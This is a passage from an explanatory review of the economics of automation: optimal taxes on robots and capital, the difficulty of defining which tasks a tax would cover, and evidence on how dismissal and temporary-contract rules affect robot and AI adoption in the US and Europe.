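Studies of actual tax breaks give some support to both sides. Zwick cites research finding that American counties that benefited more from bonus depreciation gained employment, while wages did not change. In another study, firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones. We would expect the second finding if some of the equipment automated routine work. The model has only one kind of worker, so it cannot reproduce this finding.

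In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), Nakatani and Miyamoto treat unskilled workers, whom automation displaces, as a separate group. They find that the best robot tax for the United States is zero in their main case and that the best tax on capital income is small, because in the long run the lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. This weakens the case for taxing robots to help the unskilled. It challenges Acemoglu and colleagues less, because they argue that employment is too low, and their argument would hold even if nobody cared about redistribution.

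Economists are still studying the question with task-based models, as Kleven and Zidar (2026) do in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) support an automation tax on different grounds. They argue that a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings, while its competitors bear most of the loss when those workers spend less.

### Which tasks would the tax cover?

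A tax authority can distinguish buildings from computers, but it would struggle to identify which computers do work that people should be doing. Katz suggested that researchers could match types of equipment with the occupations they affect, though he expected this to be daunting. The same software may help an accountant in one firm and replace an accountant in another. Katz also considered tying a firm's capital tax to whether it keeps its workers, but firms hire and dismiss people for many reasons unrelated to machines.

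The effects of some technologies would also be hard to judge in advance. Driverless trucks might save little money and put many drivers out of work, or they might make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets open and create jobs in local delivery. And if foreign competitors automate, an American firm that keeps its workers to avoid a tax could lose its whole business. Katz cites French evidence that automation raised employment in industries exposed to international competition, but not in others.

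Firms would have a strong incentive to relabel their equipment to avoid an automation tax. Zwick illustrated this with a slide on which a "research robot" is renamed a "research darobot". Bonus depreciation has already created work for consultants who help firms reclassify parts of buildings as equipment, and he expected an automation tax to raise employment most among accountants.

Acemoglu agreed at the conference that the practicality of the tax needed more thought. He said the government could instead cut payroll taxes and reduce the tax advantages of capital, neither of which requires identifying tasks. Katz preferred wage subsidies and training for the workers most at risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) still lists a robot tax and equal taxation of labor and capital as separate options.

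### The authors' own advice

The 2020 brief, as MIT Sloan describes it, focuses on the gap between taxes on labor and capital and on the generous depreciation allowances that helped widen it. In the longer paper, Acemoglu and colleagues would tax capital more by raising the corporate tax or reducing depreciation allowances. They regard a wealth tax as less direct, because it would not necessarily raise the tax on using a machine. To reach their optimal labor tax, the government would have to abolish most of the payroll tax.

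They also suggest that better taxes may not be enough. If years of low capital taxes have steered research toward automation, firms will keep choosing among technologies designed to replace workers. The government might then need to subsidize research into technologies that create new tasks for people. They leave estimating the size of this effect to later work.

The MIT Stone Center applied this argument to AI in October 2026, contending that a fairer tax code would weaken the incentive to build systems that replace people. This is the Center's own extension of the 2020 results, and its article does not quote Manera. The Brookings summary of the paper quotes Acemoglu but not Manera, and the record of the conference discussion contains replies only from Acemoglu and Restrepo. In the paper, Manera and his co-authors mention AI as one of several automation technologies, alongside robots and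 specialized software.

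## How do hiring and firing rules affect automation?

Taxes that favor capital make machines cheaper relative to workers, but firms also care about how quickly they can change the number of machines or workers when sales rise or fall. For workers, this depends partly on employment protection legislation, the laws that govern dismissals and the use of temporary contracts. Manera's theoretical paper with Michele Fornino and his empirical paper with Martina Uccioli both suggest that strict rules push firms toward labor-saving technology. But other economists have found fewer robots and less AI in countries where it is harder to dismiss workers.

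### Why a firm might keep workers who cost more than robots

Fornino and Manera consider a single task in which a robot can fully replace a worker and does the work for less. They show that the firm will still employ some people if its sales fluctuate unpredictably, robots are costly to install and remove, and the firm can hire and dismiss workers quickly.

In an invented example, a warehouse needs ten packers in an ordinary week and fifteen in a busy one. About 12 weeks a year are busy, but the manager can't tell in advance which. A robot packs as much as a worker and costs $500 a week all year, because installing or removing one takes months. A worker costs $800 a week, can start on Monday and leaves when orders fall.

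For each of the ten jobs that last all year, a robot costs $26,000 a year and a worker $41,600, so the warehouse uses robots. For each of the other five, a robot still costs $26,000, but a worker costs only $9,600 for the 12 busy weeks. The warehouse therefore hires five people whenever orders rise, although a robot costs less per week. Even if a robot's cost fell to $300 a week, or $15,600 a year, a worker would still cost less for these jobs. But if a robot cost $26,000 and recruitment and severance added more than $16,400 a year to the cost of each of these five jobs, the warehouse would use robots for all fifteen.

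In the model, there is also a limit to how many robots a firm wants, even if robots are free. In slightly simplified notation, it is

Rₘₐₓ = [S / (ρ + δ) − p] / (cδ)

where S is what one robot saves each year in labor costs, ρ is the rate at which the firm discounts future money, δ is the share of robots that wear out each year and p is the purchase price. The adjustment cost is c, the amount by which each extra robot installed in a year raises the cost of installing the next one.

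Suppose a robot saves $7,500 a year, the discount rate is 5 percent and a tenth of robots wear out each year. A robot is then worth $50,000 to the firm. If it costs $30,000 to buy and c is $1,000, the firm will install at most 20 a year, because installing the twentieth costs $20,000. Once the firm has 200 robots, those 20 only replace the ones that wear out. If robots were free to buy, the most it could maintain would rise from 200 to 500, and people would still do any work beyond what 500 robots could handle.

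The workers who remain have less secure jobs. In simulations of the model, firms hire them in short bursts when demand jumps and let them go when it falls. Fornino and Manera mention Tesla, which tried for months to expand Model 3 production through automation, then hired thousands of workers to catch up with orders.

### Matching the model to American factories

To estimate how many jobs are at stake, Fornino and Manera extended the model to 13 US manufacturing industries. They set each industry's robot productivity to match the number of robots per worker in 2014. They set the adjustment cost to match the growth in robot use between 2010 and 2014, given the fall in robot prices. The estimated adjustment cost was high because firms had responded little to the lower prices.

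They checked this against figures they had not used to fit the model. In 2014 a typical spot-welding robot in the US car industry cost about $33,000, while programming, installation, safety barriers and project management added about $100,000. These extra costs were about three times the price of the robot, close to the model's ratio of 3.3 for the car industry. The extra costs also help explain why the robot's price matters so little, since cutting it by 70 percent would reduce the cost of the whole system by only about 17 percent.

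In the model, that 70 percent price cut reduces manufacturing employment by 0.11 percent, or 1,100 jobs in a workforce of a million. If adjustment costs fall by 70 percent instead, about 10,000 of the million jobs are lost. If workers' productivity relative to robots falls by 70 percent, about 200,000 jobs disappear. The changes also reinforce each other, since firms respond more to cheap robots when robots are easy to install.

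Some of these job losses are small because wages fall. When workers' productivity relative to robots falls by 25 percent, lower pay prevents about half of the potential job losses. Workers who keep their jobs at lower pay are still worse off, so the employment figures understate the harm.

The paper also reports a semi-elasticity, which here means the percentage fall in employment when firms add one robot per thousand employees. It is between 0.01 and 0.1 percent in the 2020 draft, and Fornino and Manera give the upper end as 0.12 percent in the published version. In a workforce of a million, this means 1,000 more robots and between 100 and 1,200 fewer jobs, or 0.1 to 1.2 jobs per robot. The effect is smallest when firms buy robots because the price fell and largest when they buy them because robots became better at the work.

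Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a fall of 0.2 percent in the employment rate of affected local labor markets. This is larger than any fall in the model's range, even though the model is meant to describe the worst case. The gap may partly be because a local estimate can include jobs lost in shops and services when factory workers have less to spend. The model could also understate the effect of robot prices. If many firms were still responding to cheaper robots in 2014, four years of data would make adjustment costs look higher than they are.

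If the purchase price of robots has little effect on employment, a tax on buying them will save few jobs. Fornino and Manera write that such a tax might not be enough if robots become more productive and easier to install, and that lower payroll or income taxes for low-paid workers might do much more. An automation tax raises employment by over 1 percent in Manera's paper with Acemoglu and Restrepo, but that model has no adjustment costs of this kind, and the tax covers all equipment in the affected tasks.

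### What happens when workers are hard to dismiss?

Fornino and Manera study labor law by adding a cost of hiring and dismissing workers to their model. As this cost rises relative to the cost of adjusting robots, firms lose the flexibility that made workers worth employing, and long-run employment falls toward zero. Most of the fall occurs before workers become as costly to adjust as robots.

In one simulation, where the price of robots suddenly drops to zero, firms that face high dismissal costs shed workers more slowly at first, but after about ten years they employ fewer people than firms in the flexible market. The flexible market eventually loses about 80 percent of its jobs, and the rigid one loses nearly all. If the price falls gradually instead, firms in the rigid market start cutting jobs earlier to spread the dismissals over more years. These simulations hold wages fixed and use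 illustrative numbers, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

A recent study supports the prediction about employment. Matjaž Koman and colleagues used 164,048 yearly observations of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026), they found that when a country tightens employment protection, its firms change their employment less when output changes, but also employ fewer people overall. This doesn't show that robots replaced workers, since firms might have produced less.

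In the model, employment protection is only a cost, but it may also benefit firms. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, argues in *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026) that weaker protection can raise turnover, which may make it harder to adopt technologies that depend on experienced staff. Firms may also be more willing to train people who are likely to stay.

Fornino and Manera assume that robots can fully replace workers because they want to find the most jobs that automation could destroy. If robots can do only part of a task, more jobs survive. The assumption could also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether strict hiring and firing rules result in more robots or fewer. When a robot does everything a worker does, costly dismissals make the robot more attractive. But a new machine may need people to program and supply it, or the firm may have to reorganize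 its staff before it can use the machine. Costly dismissals then make automation more expensive, so strict rules could lead to fewer robots.

### When Europe made temporary work easier

*Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, latest version 2024, first written in 2021) uses European reforms to study how firms respond to changes in labor law. The OECD scores each country's rules on temporary work from 0 to 6, based on which jobs may be temporary, how often an employer can renew a contract and how long the contracts can last. Manera and Uccioli looked for scores that fell by at least 20 percent in a single year and found them in Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden between 2001 and 2007. Italy, for instance, had allowed temporary contracts only for a short list of reasons until it added a generic one in 2001.

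The data on innovation come from the Community Innovation Survey, in which European firms with at least ten employees report what they have introduced in the past three years. A product innovation is a new or much improved good or service, such as a phone with a camera. A process innovation is a new way of producing or delivering something, such as automation equipment or better software. It only has to be new to the firm. This makes the survey more useful here than patent records, which would miss a firm that buys a robot without inventing anything. Only about 8 percent of innovating firms had patented an invention.

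Manera and Uccioli compared manufacturing in the five reform countries with manufacturing in 13 others from 2000 to 2016. Their simpler regression is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βₛSᵢₜ + βₗLᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is an outcome in country i and year t, such as the share of innovating firms with a new product. α captures lasting differences between countries, λ captures changes common to all of them, and ε is what remains unexplained. S equals 1 in a reform country during the first five years after its reform, and L equals 1 after that, so βₛ is the short-run effect and βₗ is the long-run effect.

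| Outcome | Before the reform | First five years | Later years | 95% interval, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that innovate | 45% | +3.3 points | +6.1 points | −2.3 to +12.2 |
| Innovators with a new product | 67% | +1.9 points | +9.7 points | +0.5 to +17.2 |
| Innovators with a new process | 68% | −0.7 points | −5.1 points | −16.4 to +4.7 |
| Innovators with only a new process | 27% | −0.5 points | −9.0 points | −14.4 to −4.4 |

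In the long run, the share of innovating firms with a new product rose by about 10 percentage points, a 15 percent increase. The share with only a new process fell by about 10 points, or 35 percent. Manera and Uccioli conclude that firms shifted from innovations meant to cut labor costs toward new products.

These two changes are largely the same change, because a firm that had only improved its processes and then launches a product leaves one group and joins the other. The share of innovators with any new process did not fall significantly. The evidence that more innovating firms introduced new products is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fewer firms changed how they produce. The survey also samples different firms in each round, so it can't show individual firms switching.

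Process innovation is also only a rough measure of automation, because many new processes have nothing to do with replacing workers. Among innovating firms, about 80 percent of those that called lower labor costs highly important had introduced a new process, but so had 48 percent of those that called them irrelevant.

### Did the reforms cause the change?

The comparison is valid only if innovation in the reform countries would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the others. Manera and Uccioli found no significant difference in trends before the reforms. They also reassigned the reforms to random countries and years many times. Only 1.6 percent of these fictitious reforms produced as strong a statistical result for the ratio of process to product innovators as the real ones. The mix of industries changed little, so the shift does not appear to come from factories closing in some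 industries and opening in others.

There are only five reform countries, and the effects appear six or more years after the reforms. Manera and Uccioli offer sensible reasons for the delay, such as firms waiting for permanent staff to retire and finishing projects already under way. But for several of these countries, those later years include the financial crisis and the euro crisis, which hit Greece, Italy and Portugal especially hard. The controls include each country's economic growth before 2000, which can't fully account for a crisis a decade later. Spain, a comparison country, also suffered badly, so the crisis affected both groups.

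They explain their findings with a model that builds on Fornino and Manera's. In the model, permanent workers are more productive because they know the firm, but the firm must decide how many to employ before it knows what demand will be. It can add temporary workers when demand is high, up to a legal limit. A product innovation raises the value of everything the firm makes, while a process innovation raises only the output of permanent workers, because temporary workers don't stay long enough to learn the new methods.

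Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm has ten permanent workers who each make 1.2 units and may hire two temporary workers who each make one. In a busy period it makes 14 units. It can either adopt a new process that makes permanent workers 10 percent more productive, which adds 1.2 units, or improve the product so that each unit sells for 7 percent more, which is worth the same as 0.98 extra units. It chooses the new process. If the law then lets it hire ten temporary workers, it makes 22 units in a busy period. The new process still adds only 1.2 units, but the better product is now worth 1.54, so the firm improves the product instead.

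The result depends on the assumption that new processes help only permanent workers. Some equipment makes a job so simple that a newcomer can learn it in an hour, and easier temporary hiring would make that kind of process innovation more attractive too.

### Fewer robots where dismissals are harder

Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, compared the growth in robots per worker from 2006 to 2016 across eight sectors in 18 European countries and the United States. Robot use grew more slowly where workers had more legal protection against dismissal. This link was significant for rules that limit when a firm may dismiss someone, but not for rules about the procedure it must follow.

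The relationship was weaker in industries that use a lot of capital and roughly disappeared in those that use the most. Traverso and colleagues explain this with the "hold-up" problem. Once a firm has bought expensive equipment, workers it can't easily replace are in a strong position to demand higher pay, because a stoppage would leave the equipment idle. Robots reduce that risk, so firms in these industries have an extra reason to buy them when workers are well protected.

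Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, found the opposite overall relationship. In a sample of advanced and developing economies, those with more labor-friendly institutions invested more in robots, especially in industries with large costs that firms cannot recover. Both studies still find that worker protection favors robots more where firms have a lot of money tied up in equipment. Presidente's analysis concerns unions and bargaining power, which may affect firms differently from dismissal law, since a strong union can raise wages even where firms can easily dismiss workers.

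The evidence on AI is closer to that of Traverso and colleagues. In a paper for the European Commission, *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, Canton (2026) found that firms adopt less AI in countries with stricter employment protection. In Canton's model, a firm has to reorganize its workforce to use a new technology, so when reorganizing is expensive, only the firms that gain most from the technology adopt it. Large established firms may hold back even if they are very productive, because they have the most staff to reorganize.

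Canton gives the figures in a Dutch article, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026). They combine a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms with the OECD's index of rules on collective dismissals. In a country that scores one point higher on the index, the share of firms using AI is about 9.5 percentage points lower, after accounting for differences in productivity, industry, firm size, exports and access to skilled staff. For cloud computing, the difference is 1.9 points and is not statistically significant. Canton argues that a firm can add cloud computing without changing who does what, whereas AI often requires new roles and retraining.

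However, the effect for digital security is 9.9 points, slightly larger than for AI. It is hard to see why better security would require a firm to dismiss or reassign more people than cloud computing does. Countries with strict dismissal rules may be slower to adopt many digital technologies for other reasons. The AI estimate is very large given that only about 13 percent of Dutch firms use AI, which is another reason to doubt that it measures the effect of the law alone.

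The cost of reorganizing varies widely between countries. In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (2025), Coatanlem and Coste estimated from 250 restructuring plans that large firms pay the equivalent of 31 months of average salary in Germany, 7 in the United States, and 2 or 3 in Denmark and Switzerland. Denmark combines easier dismissals with generous support for people who lose their jobs, and Canton cites it as a country where firms adopt more of the technologies that require reorganization.

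### Can both sets of findings be right?

Manera and Uccioli examined rules on temporary contracts, while Traverso and colleagues, like Canton, examined rules on dismissal. A firm that can hire temporary workers has less need for machines to meet peaks in demand, but it still can't cheaply replace its permanent staff with machines. Making it easier to hire temporary workers could therefore reduce automation even if making it easier to dismiss staff increased it. When Manera and Uccioli repeated their analysis with reforms to the rules for permanent workers, they found no significant effect, although those reforms were smaller.

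The studies also measure different outcomes. Manera and Uccioli count how many innovating firms introduced a new process, so a factory that installs one robot counts as much as one that installs a thousand, while Traverso and colleagues count the robots themselves. Both studies could be correct if strict rules led many small firms to make modest improvements to their processes but kept a few large firms from buying many robots. The findings on firm size give this some support, since Manera and Uccioli found the strongest response among firms with fewer than 50 employees, while Canton found the largest differences between countries among big firms.

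Manera and Uccioli's method is better suited to finding causes because it follows countries before and after a change in the law. Labor law hardly changes within countries in the data that Traverso and colleagues use, so they mostly compare countries with strict rules to countries with lenient ones, and Canton has data from only one year. Countries also differ in many other ways that affect technology, and controls can account for only some of them. But Manera and Uccioli have no data on robots, so their results are only indirect evidence that labor law affects automation.

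Timing could also explain part of the disagreement. In Fornino and Manera's simulation of a sudden fall in robot prices, strict rules protect jobs for about ten years before the effect reverses. Firms in Canton's survey had been able to use generative AI for only a few years. If AI resembles the robots in the simulation, we would expect lower adoption in countries with strict rules in 2025, but we could infer little from that about which countries will have automated more by 2035.
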